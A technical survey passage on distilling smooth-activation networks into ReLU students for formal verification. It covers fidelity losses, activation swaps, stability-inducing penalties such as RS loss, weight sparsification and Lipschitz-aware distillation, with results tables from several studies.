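A classifier's last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and class j gets exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). A confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, which leaves little information about how it ranks the others. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a temperature τ before applying the softmax, so that the probabilities become more even. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the usual loss, which up to a constant is

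α · (−log p(y)) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(softmax(t/τ) ‖ softmax(s/τ)).

Here t and s are the teacher's and student's logits, and p(y) is the student's probability for the true class at temperature 1. The term with α is the ordinary task loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dividing the logits by τ shrinks the gradients, and the factor τ² compensates for this (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarially Robust Distillation*).

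Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the picture shows a cat. The teacher's logits are (4, 2, 0) and the student's are (4, 0, 2), so the student has swapped dog and truck. Both networks give "cat" a probability of 87%, so both have a task loss of 0.143. At τ = 1 the divergence is 0.203. At τ = 4 the teacher's probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%, and the divergence multiplied by τ² rises to 0.967. With α = ½ the total loss is 0.173 at τ = 1 and 0.555 at τ = 4, so the higher temperature penalises the swap much more heavily.

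As τ grows further, this term approaches a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the student's and teacher's logits, provided both have the same mean, so every class counts equally. Stanton and colleagues suggest a moderate value such as τ = 4 when the student is much smaller than the teacher, so that the student uses its limited capacity on the classes the teacher rates most likely.

If the aim is fidelity, α, the weight on the true labels, should be zero. Stanton and colleagues found that mixing in the true labels tends to lower agreement with the teacher, because it trains the student to differ from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. The softmax never changes which class scores highest, so the engineer can remove it after training and state the property to be verified in terms of logits. However, the divergence can be zero while the logits differ, because adding the same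 constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the engineer later wants to bound the difference between the logits themselves, training with squared error on the logits avoids this problem.

### Starting from the teacher's weights

If the student has the same shape as the teacher, the engineer can copy the weights, replace each smooth activation with a ReLU and train briefly to correct the resulting error. This works well for GELU, which never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, but not for tanh, which levels off at 1 while ReLU keeps rising. Each tanh unit would need at least two ReLUs, as in the running example, so the layer would at least double in width.

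Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, compared the two starting points at equal size. They measured only accuracy and ran no verifier:

| Network | Trained with GELU | Trained with ReLU from scratch | GELU weights copied, one epoch with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 51.49% | 46.6% | 51.55% |
| ResNet | 94.03% | 93.8% | 93.05% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 69.6% | 70.15% |

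Copying was much better for the perceptron, slightly better for the vision transformer and slightly worse for the ResNet. Shvetsov and colleagues explain that replacing GELU with ReLU does little damage because 58% to 71% of the inputs to the activation functions in the trained GELU networks were negative. GELU's output is small for negative inputs, and ReLU sets it to zero.

Results on language models are similar. *MoEfication* (2021) converted BERT-Large from GELU to ReLU, and the new model's pre-training loss came close to the original's after 400 training steps. The ReLU model scored 93.1% on one language task and 84.8% on another, compared with 93.5% and 85.2% for the original. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) describes the same quick recovery for Falcon, which uses GELU, and Llama, which uses the similar function SiLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) switches from SiLU to ReLU in the last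 5% to 20% of training, and the loss jumps at the switch and then recovers. These models still contain softmax attention, so changing the activation does not by itself make them piecewise linear.

A gradual change can reduce the shock. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, use the function x · Φ(λx), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It equals GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. They train λ along with the weights for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily to about 160, where the function is within about 0.001 of ReLU. Finally they substitute ReLU without any further training:

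| Dataset and network | GELU, before → after swap | Hardened λ-GELU, before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, perceptron | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST, perceptron | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| TinyImageNet, DeiT | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

The figures are validation accuracies. On Adult, a table of census records, the swap looks harmless only because hardening had already lowered accuracy by four points. On the language model GPT-2, the swap failed badly with or without hardening. Pérez-Corral and colleagues give verification as one motive for the method but did not test it.

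The teacher's weights usually can't be copied into a smaller student. If the teacher's hidden layers have 384 units and the student's have 192, the weight matrices have different shapes, and there is no rule for choosing which teacher unit each student unit should copy. Copying still works if the student drops whole layers and keeps the rest at their original width, or if it is made by pruning units from the teacher. Otherwise, training has to start from random weights.

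That is a handicap, as an experiment by Stanton and colleagues shows. They distilled a ResNet-20, a ReLU image classifier, into a student with the same architecture, so a perfect solution existed in every run. Training found it only when the student started close enough to the teacher's final weights. The student's starting weights were a blend of those weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher in the blend, training settled on a poor solution that often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights gave no benefit.

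### Why a low average error is not enough

In the running example, where S imitates tanh(x), the mean squared error on [−2, 2] is 0.012 and the largest error is 0.24, at x = 1 and x = −1. On [−10, 10] the mean squared error falls to 0.0025, because both functions are almost flat over most of the wider interval, but the largest error is still 0.24. An engineer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the student had improved fivefold.

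A property can fail at a single point, so the student's largest error is the one that matters. Training can reduce this error in several ways, but none of them proves a bound on it.

The simplest method is to draw training inputs from the whole verification region instead of reusing the teacher's training data. This works well for a controller with two or three inputs, where a fine grid is feasible, but badly for images. Suppose the region is a box around an image of 784 pixels, and the gap between the networks changes linearly across the box, at the same rate for every pixel. The gap is largest at one corner, where all the pixels' effects add up. At a random point most of these effects cancel, and the gap's typical change from its value at the center is about 48 times smaller than at that corner. Even the largest change among a million random points would be only about a tenth of the change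 at the corner.

Searching for inputs where the student and teacher disagree is much more efficient. The engineer starts at a random point in the region, computes the gradient of the gap between the two networks' outputs, moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that widens the gap, and clips the result back into the region. After some tens of these steps, the engineer adds the point to the training set with the teacher's output as its target. Training and searching then alternate. In the linear example, this search goes straight to the worst corner. For real networks, the gap has many local maxima, so the search may miss the largest error and gives only a lower bound on it.

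Extra inputs also make the student's task harder. Stanton and colleagues distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that the student agreed with the teacher on less of the distillation data as they added more varied images. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 60% of the images it had trained on. It still agreed with the teacher on more test images than students trained with several milder schemes did. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered agreement on the test images. The test images were natural photographs, so these results do not show whether unnatural inputs would help across a verification box, which consists mostly of unnatural images.

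### Training on the largest error

Another remedy changes the loss. Squared error treats a hundred small errors as equal to one error ten times as large. A smooth maximum gives the large one more influence. If eᵢ is the error at sample i, one common choice is

(1/β) · log Σ exp(βeᵢ).

The log-sum-exp loss, (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(βeᵢ), is never below the largest of the n sample errors eᵢ and exceeds it by at most log(n)/β. Its gradient weights each sample in proportion to exp(βeᵢ), so with β = 20 an error of 0.24 counts about 55 times as much as an error of 0.04. A very large β makes training depend on a handful of samples at a time, which can make it unstable.

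In the running example, if training may only multiply the student's output by a factor k, minimizing the mean squared error on [−2, 2] gives k = 0.879 and a largest error of 0.118. Minimizing the largest error instead gives k = 0.863 and reduces that error to 0.101. This is 14% lower, while the mean squared error is about 7% higher. The
second choice is better here because the property depends on the largest error.

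Sobolev training matches derivatives as well as outputs. It adds a term such as μ‖∇S(x) − ∇T(x)‖² to the loss, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input and μ sets the weight of the term. At x = 0.5 in the running example, the outputs differ by only 0.04, but the slopes are 1 and 0.79, so the gap widens as x increases. Matching slopes therefore gives the student information about the teacher near each sample point as well as at it.

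The slope of a ReLU student is constant on each linear piece and depends on the biases only through which units are active. A small change in a bias moves the breakpoints but leaves the slope unchanged at almost every sample. So the derivative term in the loss adjusts the steepness of the pieces but gives no direct signal about where they should begin and end, which has to come from the ordinary error term.

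### Input-gradient alignment and its robustness claim

Matching every derivative of a classifier is expensive, since each class has its own gradient. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, match just one gradient per image, that of the task loss. Their method, KDIGA, adds this term to the usual distillation loss:

λ · ‖∇ₓ CE(S(x), y) − ∇ₓ CE(T(x), y)‖₂,

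where CE is the cross-entropy, the same quantity as the task loss above, and λ is a constant. The reasoning behind it is that ordinary distillation fixes the student's outputs at the training images but leaves their slopes free. Two networks can agree exactly at an image and diverge quickly on either side of it.

Shao and colleagues call a classifier δ-robust if changing any image in the dataset by up to δ never changes its predicted class. Their proposition states that if the teacher is δ-robust, a "perfect student" trained with KDIGA is at least δ-robust too. A perfect student has a distillation loss of exactly zero on every image in the dataset. The proof also assumes local linearity, meaning that both networks are linear throughout the robust region around each image.

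The argument has three steps:

1. Zero loss means that at each image x the student's outputs equal the teacher's and the gradients of their task losses are equal.
2. From this, Shao and colleagues conclude that the gradients of all the class scores are equal.
3. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at x are the same function, so S(x + e) = T(x + e) for every allowed change e. The teacher's class does not change, so the student's doesn't either.

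The second step holds for two classes but can fail for three. The gradient of the task loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, where each weight is the class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. Two networks can have the same weighted sum but different class-score gradients. With two classes, the sum still fixes the difference between the two scores, and only that difference decides the class. For a three-class counterexample, suppose both networks give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some image of the first class, and the teacher's scores stay constant nearby. The weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If one input makes the student's three scores change at rates 0, 10 and −20, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 0, the same as the teacher's, but raising that input by 0.13 lifts the student's second class above its first. Matching the gradient of every class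 score would repair the proof but require many more gradient computations.

The perfect-student assumption conflicts with the KDIGA loss. That loss includes the task loss, which reaches zero only if the student gives the true class a probability of exactly 1. No finite logits do that, and as the probability approaches 1, all the weights in the sum approach zero, so in the limit the gradient term would constrain nothing. Dropping the task loss removes the contradiction, but the assumption still requires the student to imitate the teacher perfectly on the training data. Stanton and colleagues could not achieve this even when the student had the same architecture as the teacher, unless they started it close to the teacher's weights.

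The proposition requires local linearity, which excludes the teachers of most interest here, because a tanh or GELU network is curved everywhere. A ReLU student that is linear throughout the region will in practice have no unstable neurons there. An exact verifier would then have no neurons to split on and could check the property almost immediately, so the proposition applies to the students that are easiest to verify.

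Shao and colleagues also derive a bound without these assumptions. At any point within δ of x, the task losses of the two networks differ by at most the sum of five terms: each network's largest departure from a linear loss within the neighbourhood, each network's loss at x, and δ times the gradient mismatch. For a KDIGA student on CIFAR-10, the departure from linearity alone averaged about 4.9 at a radius of 8/255. Guaranteeing the right class requires a loss below 0.69, so the bound is far too loose to certify anything, though it ranks the training methods in roughly the right order.

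The experiments support the method better than the theory does. They include a case that is rare in this literature, a vision transformer with GELU units teaching a ReLU network, ResNet-18. Shao and colleagues used attacks, not a verifier, so the last column is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy:

| Network, tested on ImageNet | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.003 |
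|---|---|---|
| Teacher: ViT-S/16 (GELU) | 77.6% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary distillation | 69.0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18, KDIGA | 60.0% | 32.7% |
| Teacher: ResNet-50 (ReLU), adversarially trained | 63.1% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary distillation | 66.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, KDIGA | 54.2% | 37.5% |

Gradient alignment made both students far more robust but reduced their clean accuracy. A robust student may still imitate its teacher poorly. The KDIGA student of the vision transformer resisted attacks better than its teacher did, which means that the two networks respond differently to small changes in the image. That difference is welcome if the student will be deployed, but if it is meant to stand in for the teacher, a proof that the student is robust could be badly misleading.

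### Controllers: collecting states with DAgger

The teacher's past runs are a poor training set for a controller, because a controller's output affects the system's next state and so its own next input. Suppose a teacher balances a pole so well that it never leans more than two degrees. A student trained on those runs has no examples beyond two degrees. If a slight error lets the pole lean three degrees, the student is outside the range it was trained on, and its next error is likely to be larger.

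The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the teacher, record each state with the teacher's action, and train a student on these pairs.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute what the teacher would have done in each of those states and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Retrain the student on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

The student controls the system, and the teacher supplies the answers. In early rounds the teacher can take over some of the steps, so that a bad student does not fill the dataset with crashes. Step 3 is slow and expensive when the teacher is a human expert, but here the teacher is a network, so each answer takes one evaluation. Dey and colleagues' small controllers got part of the same benefit more simply, because their data included states the teacher had visited while still learning and making mistakes.

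DAgger concentrates on states that occur in simulated runs, but a property usually covers every state in a region, so the engineer should add samples from the rest of the region. Counterexamples from the exact verifier can also be useful samples. When the verifier finds one for the student, the engineer evaluates the teacher at the same state. If the teacher's action satisfies the property, the student has imitated the teacher poorly there, and the engineer should add the state to the training set. Otherwise, the teacher violates the property too, and the fault is in the teacher itself.

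### How closely students match their teachers

A student's accuracy is a poor measure of its fidelity to the teacher. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40% of inputs. High agreement can also mislead, because two good classifiers often agree just by both being right. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues compared each student with one distilled from a different teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did.

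Their 2021 results set the expectations for later work. The teachers were mostly ReLU networks. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both networks choose the same class. On handwritten digits, a small network called LeNet-5 reached over 99% agreement with a teacher of the same architecture, given enough images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 stayed below 80% with a teacher of the same architecture, even with 50,000 added synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best scheme reached 86%. Doubling the student's depth added only two or three percentage points. Training the smaller ResNet-20 for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training data only from 79% to 83%.

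*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students with the same architecture as their teacher never fully agreed with it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a language model's agreement with its teacher correlates only weakly with its performance on reasoning tasks, so a good benchmark score is little evidence that a student matches its teacher.

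The largest recent study is by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, who trained more than 4,000 models. As a control, they trained networks with the student's architecture on the labels alone, without a teacher. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each network disagreed with the teacher, for students whose loss gave the teacher 90% of the weight:

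| Teacher and data | Student | Activation | Control | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | Same architecture | ReLU | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet with augmentation | Same architecture | ReLU | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ReLU | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Nano-GPT, Shakespeare text | Same architecture | GELU | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Nano-GPT, Shakespeare text | Half the width | GELU | 25.2% | 21.4% |

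Distillation achieved almost nothing in the first row because that teacher had learned its training images almost perfectly, so its outputs on them were nearly the same as the labels. Randomly changing the training images made the teacher less certain, which gave the student more to learn from it. Similarly, when Stanton and colleagues split a dataset in two and trained the teacher on one half, students distilled on the other half had higher fidelity to the teacher than students distilled on the teacher's half.

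Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that distillation increased agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than on its correct answers. For Nano-GPT, agreement rose by up to 10 points on mistakes and a little over 2 points on correct answers. They regard this as a safety concern, which it is if the student is deployed as an improved product. But a student used as evidence about its teacher has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, because verification is supposed to find them. The gain on correct answers may be smaller partly because the control already matched most of them, which left less room for improvement.

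Checking whether the student and teacher choose the same class is a coarse test, because a property with a margin also depends on the scores. In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) tested whether students preserve the teacher's confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen class. The teacher was BERT, a GELU language model with 12 layers and 109 million parameters, fine-tuned for six classification tasks. The students were TinyBERT models with four or six layers, and the last stage of their training used the squared error between their logits and the teacher's. Vengertsev and Sherman required the root-mean-square difference in confidence between teacher and student to be at most 0.05 over the training data.

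Six-layer students met this limit on three of the six tasks, and four-layer students on none. After adjustments to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, the six-layer students also met it on the other three, with little change in accuracy. But the limit applies to training data. On the evaluation data, only sentiment analysis was under 0.05, and the other five tasks ranged from 0.055 to 0.093 even after tuning. The measure also leaves out every input on which the two networks choose different classes, and these are the worst failures of imitation. Vengertsev and Sherman call the student an "implicit abstraction" of the teacher, borrowing a term from software verification, where an abstraction normally comes with a proof that certain properties carry over to the original. Their evidence comes from tests on data, and they did not use a verifier.

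### Separating the change of activation from the change of size

Distilling a smooth teacher into a small ReLU student changes both the activation and the size, and a single fidelity score cannot show which change caused the loss. The experiments above isolate each change, but in different networks. Shvetsov and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU at full size and lost at most one point of accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning. Halving the width of Nano-GPT's student, with GELU kept throughout, raised its disagreement with the teacher from 18.2% to 21.4%. These figures suggest that both losses can be modest, but they can't be added together, since one measures accuracy and the other agreement. The activation can matter more, as in GPT-2, where Pérez-Corral and colleagues measured a perplexity of 30.5 with ReLU and 28.5 with GELU at the same size (lower is better).

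To measure separately how much error comes from changing the activation and how much from shrinking the network, an engineer can train an intermediate network R with the teacher's size but ReLU activations. The gap between the teacher T and R is due to the activation, and the remaining gap between R and the small student S is due to size. At every input, the total gap is at most the sum of the two. If T and R already differ too much, a larger student will not help, and the engineer should fine-tune R for longer or use more ReLUs per smooth unit. If most of the gap lies between R and S, the student needs more capacity or better training inputs. Because R and S are both piecewise linear, an exact verifier can in principle find the largest difference between them, although R may be too large in practice.

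## Training the student so that the verifier has less to search

Verification time depends on the student's internal structure, which imitation training leaves largely undetermined. The engineer can add terms to the loss that favour fewer unstable neurons, fewer weights or gentler slopes, and can simplify the student again after training. Most of the evidence comes from ReLU classifiers trained on labels, without a teacher. The experimenters measured accuracy, so how much these methods reduce fidelity to a teacher has to be inferred. The one group below that tested its method on distilled students worked on controllers and used verifiers that are not exact.

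### A penalty on unstable neurons

The best-known term of this kind is the ReLU stability loss, or RS loss, which Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. At each training step, the method computes bounds l and u on the input of every ReLU over a small box around the training image. For each unit it then adds to the loss, multiplied by a small constant,

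−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable, their product is positive, and the term lies between −0.76 and −1. If the signs differ, the term rises towards 1 as the range extends further on both sides of zero. Counting unstable units would penalize them more directly, but small weight changes almost never change the count, so it provides no gradient.

The term's derivative is −u·s with respect to l and −l·s with respect to u, where s = 1 − tanh²(1 + l·u) lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore moves l in proportion to u·s and u in proportion to l·s. For a unit with l = −0.1 and u = 2, s is about 0.56, so the lower bound rises at a rate of 1.12 while the upper bound falls at a rate of 0.06. The lower bound soon crosses zero, and the unit becomes stably active.

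Because of the factor s, RS loss mainly stabilises units that are already close to stable. For a unit with l = −3 and u = 3, s is about 0.0000005, so the gradient has almost no effect on that unit.

Training on the penalty alone can make the student inaccurate, as the running example shows. On [0, 2], the second unit of S has input x − 1, with l = −1 and u = 1, and s is at its maximum of 1. Descent on the penalty shrinks the weight on x until the unit is inactive throughout the region. The student then outputs x everywhere on [0, 2], and at x = 2 its output differs from the teacher's by more than 1. In a distillation run, the imitation loss counteracts this effect, and the constant in front of the penalty determines which of the two is stronger.

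The bounds have to be quick to compute and differentiable, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. It never misses an unstable unit, but it also penalises some stable ones. Their improved version reduces this error by substituting the linear formula for any unit already known to be active. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and two active units compute x + 2 and −x + 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, while substitution gives exactly 4.

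Whether RS loss helps can depend on how the bounds are computed. On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.2, RS loss with the improved bounds cut the average number of unstable units from 198 to 108. With plain interval arithmetic, the average rose to 217, and the verifier proved slightly fewer images robust than it did without RS loss.

### How much of the speed-up comes from stability

Xiao and colleagues verified their networks with MIPVerify, the exact mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The networks were convolutional ReLU classifiers that learned from labels by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images that an attack has found. They added the measures one at a time, here for digits with a radius of 0.1:

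| Training, each row adding to the last | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Average solving time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.0% |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.2% |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.1% |
| ReLUs that rarely switch removed | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.6% |
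| RS loss | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.3% |

(The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each. The others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes.)

The weight penalty achieved far more than RS loss. Over a box of radius r, the input to a first-layer unit with weights wᵢ has a range of width 2r · Σ|wᵢ|. Shrinking the sum of absolute weights narrows that range and makes it less likely to contain zero, so the unit is more likely to be stable. The penalty also drives many weights to exactly zero, which makes the solver's constraints sparser.

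RS loss made solving another 13 times faster, but that figure excludes the time MIPVerify needs to compute bounds and set up the problem. Total time fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds per image, about a threefold speedup. On a larger network trained with RS loss, solving took 0.27 seconds and setup took 157 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also found that some problems with few unstable units took a long time, which they could not explain.

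RS loss reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At a radius of 8/255, it cut the unstable units from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%. But test accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, and the verifier's upper limit on robust accuracy, which it gets by finding counterexamples, fell from 33.5% to 22.7%. The network trained with RS loss may therefore be less robust than the one trained without it, even though the verifier proved more images robust.

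### What a student gives up

For a student with one input and one hidden layer, the trade-off is easy to calculate because each breakpoint inside the verification region is one unstable unit. The 13-piece approximation of tanh on [−2, 2] has 12 breakpoints and an error of at most 0.009. Halving the breakpoints to six leaves seven pieces and raises the error bound to 0.031. No training method can avoid this trade-off, because a student without breakpoints is a straight line and can't match a curved teacher.

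The conflict nearly disappears over a small box, since a single straight line is within 0.001 of tanh on an interval of width 0.1. RS loss therefore suits classifiers with properties about small boxes better than controllers with properties about their whole operating range. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that RS loss has a limit even for classifiers. Xiao and colleagues suspected that a robust classifier for those images may need more unstable units.

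To use RS loss in distillation, the engineer would replace the label-based loss with the imitation loss:

(1/n) Σ ‖S(xᵢ) − T(xᵢ)‖² + w · Σ −tanh(1 + l·u),

where the second sum runs over all units and training boxes, which can come from anywhere in the verification region. None of the work on RS loss described here tried this combination. A sensible way to set w is to start near zero and raise it until the largest error found between student and teacher begins to grow.

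*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* objects that all such training leaves the verifier checking a different network from the original. It proposes finding stable units during the search instead, including units that are stable only in the part of the region being examined. The objection has less force for distillation, where the student is a different network from the start. However, the engineer must measure fidelity after the last of these changes to the student, because earlier measurements apply to a different version of it.

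### Later ways to stabilise units

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compares RS loss with two methods that change the network directly. At regular intervals during training, bias shaping picks the unstable units closest to stability and shifts each one's bias just far enough to make it stable. Stable pruning deletes units whose upper bound is only slightly above zero and relies on further training to repair the damage. The paper combines each method with six ways of estimating which units are unstable.

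The networks were again ReLU classifiers trained on labels. The three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, can all split on unstable units and can be exact for ReLU networks. Xu and colleagues chose perturbation radii at which the verifiers proved about as many properties as they refuted. They had found that 89% of the instances in the 2022 verification competition took under 30 seconds, nearly always because a rough bound or a quick attack was enough.

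RS loss performed best when accuracy had to stay the same. It raised the share of stable units by 26 percentage points in a two-layer network and by 55 points in a six-layer one. Verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems and ran up to 14 times faster, depending on the verifier and network. Giving up about one point of accuracy made verification more than 30 times faster. On a convolutional network, where most units were already stable, the best method raised the stable share by only about one point.

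The simplest estimator records which units switch across the training images in the current batch, without computing any bounds, and it was among the most effective. The most precise estimator made training with RS loss more than five times slower, so Xu and colleagues concluded that it was impractical.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that uses no bounds. For each training image, the method searches the surrounding box for the point where the units behave most differently from how they behave at the image, then penalises the difference. It measures this difference by comparing the direction of each layer's vector of inputs at the two points, because the more natural measure, the number of units that change sign, has no useful gradient. The penalty gives more weight to layers with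 fewer units.

They verified ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits with α,β-CROWN and a limit of two minutes per image. The table shows networks trained for a radius of 0.3:

| Network and test radius | Training | Test accuracy | Stable units | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 parameters, 0.3 | RS loss | 98.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| | Consistency | 98.8% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| | Both | 95.4% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
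| 1.9 million parameters, 0.2 | RS loss | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| | Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| | Both | 98.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| 1.9 million parameters, 0.3 | RS loss | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Consistency | 99.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| | Both | 98.8% | 53.8% | 38.9% |

These figures probably understate the benefit of RS loss. On another network, with about 170,000 parameters, the verifier proved 3.9% of images robust at radius 0.3 when Liu and colleagues used their RS baseline. Xiao and colleagues had reached 80.7% at that radius with a network of about the same size, using RS loss with the weight penalty and pruning. The baseline may have lacked those steps or used poor settings. The gain from combining the two methods is more convincing, because it appears on the large network with almost no loss of accuracy.

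The last three rows also show that the share of stable units does not fully predict how much the verifier can prove. Consistency training alone and the combination produced nearly the same share, yet the verifier proved nothing for the first and 38.9% for the second. The combination may have tighter bounds on the units that remain unstable, since RS loss acts on the bounds and the consistency penalty acts only on sampled points.

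### Comparing training methods on the CORA benchmark

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret when the networks or settings differ. The CORA benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids part of this problem by training a single ReLU architecture with three methods, one of which is ordinary training.

The competition score for this benchmark still can't show which training method works best. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns ten points for each proof and ten for each valid counterexample, summed over all instances in the benchmark. A tool therefore earns the same score for proving 60 properties of a network and refuting 30 as for proving 30 and refuting 60. An ordinarily trained network may even look easy to verify, because a quick attack can find counterexamples if the network is fragile.

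A fair comparison of the three training methods would use the results for individual instances to count each network's proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, and would also report its accuracy. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with verification times. On their largest network at radius 0.3, adversarial training gave a slightly shorter average time than consistency training, although the verifier proved no properties of either network. The average was shorter because the verifier quickly refuted more properties of the adversarially trained network. Every other run on both networks reached the time limit.

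### Sparse weights by linear programming

Sparsity can also come after training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, take a finished ReLU network and replace its weights one layer at a time, starting from the input. For each layer they minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases under conditions that must hold for every image in a validation set:

- Each unit in this layer and the later ones stays on the same side of zero as before.
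- Each output of the layer changes by at most ε.
- The network still predicts the same class.

Once the side of zero that each unit's input falls on is fixed for an image, each ReLU is either zero or the identity for that image, so all the conditions are linear and a linear program finds the best weights. With ε = 0, processing a whole network took from 40 seconds to about 10 minutes.

With ε = 0, the layer's outputs on the validation images do not change, but the weights can change a lot. A first-layer unit for digits has 784 weights, and the 200 validation images impose at most 200 equations on them. The program uses the remaining freedom to set weights to zero.

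Most of the tests used ERAN and SafeDeep, neither of which is exact. On a network with eight layers of 200 units and a radius of 0.01, the share of images proved robust rose from 22.5% to 80% with ERAN and from 73% to 90% with SafeDeep. Accuracy on digits stayed in the same range with ε = 0 but fell to about 80% on a large network with ε = 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% across 23 classifiers of epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% across 14 classifiers of heart rhythms.

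The only test with an exact verifier used Marabou, an SMT-based tool, on a small network with two layers of 50 units. It covered 1,800 questions, each asking whether a small change could turn one of 200 images into a particular wrong digit:

| Original network | Sparse network: robust | Sparse network: not robust | Sparse network: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
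| Timed out | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Marabou proved 1,237 properties of the sparse network, compared with 41 of the original, and timeouts fell from 954 to 288. This is a large improvement for someone who intends to deploy the sparse network. But 269 of the properties proved for the sparse network are false for the original, so more than a fifth of the proofs are known to be misleading as evidence about the original. Marabou timed out on the original for another 927 of the proved properties, and some of those could also be false for it.

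Baninajjar and colleagues did not test the method on distilled students, but it would apply to them with little change. The engineer could use the teacher's predicted classes in the third condition and add a limit on the difference between the final outputs. Each extra validation input requires only one query to the teacher and further restricts how the program can change the student's behaviour. These conditions apply only to individual inputs, so they do not bound the gap between teacher and student at other inputs.

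### Lowering imitation error and slope together

*Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed for distillation from the beginning. It trains a student network to imitate an already trained controller with the same architecture. The student's loss combines the squared imitation error with (L − L*)², where L* is a target and L is an upper bound on the student's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. For tanh and ReLU networks, L is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. For sigmoid networks, each layer also contributes a factor of ¼.

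A weighted sum of the two parts would need careful tuning, so the method combines their gradients by a geometric rule. Call the gradient of the imitation error g and the gradient of the Lipschitz term h:

1. If g and h point in broadly the same direction (g · h > 0), the update follows the line that bisects the angle between them. Its length is the average of the two gradients' projections onto that line.
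2. If they conflict (g · h < 0), the update uses only the part of g that is perpendicular to h. To a first approximation, this step lowers the imitation error and leaves the Lipschitz term unchanged.

Suppose there are only two weights and g = (4, 0). If h = (1.2, 1.6), the gradients agree, and the rule gives (2.4, 1.2), which is at the same angle to both even though g is twice as long. If h = (−1.2, 1.6), the gradients conflict, and removing the part of g that lies along h leaves (2.56, 1.92), whose dot product with h is zero. In either case, the student's weights then move a small step in the direction opposite to the resulting vector.

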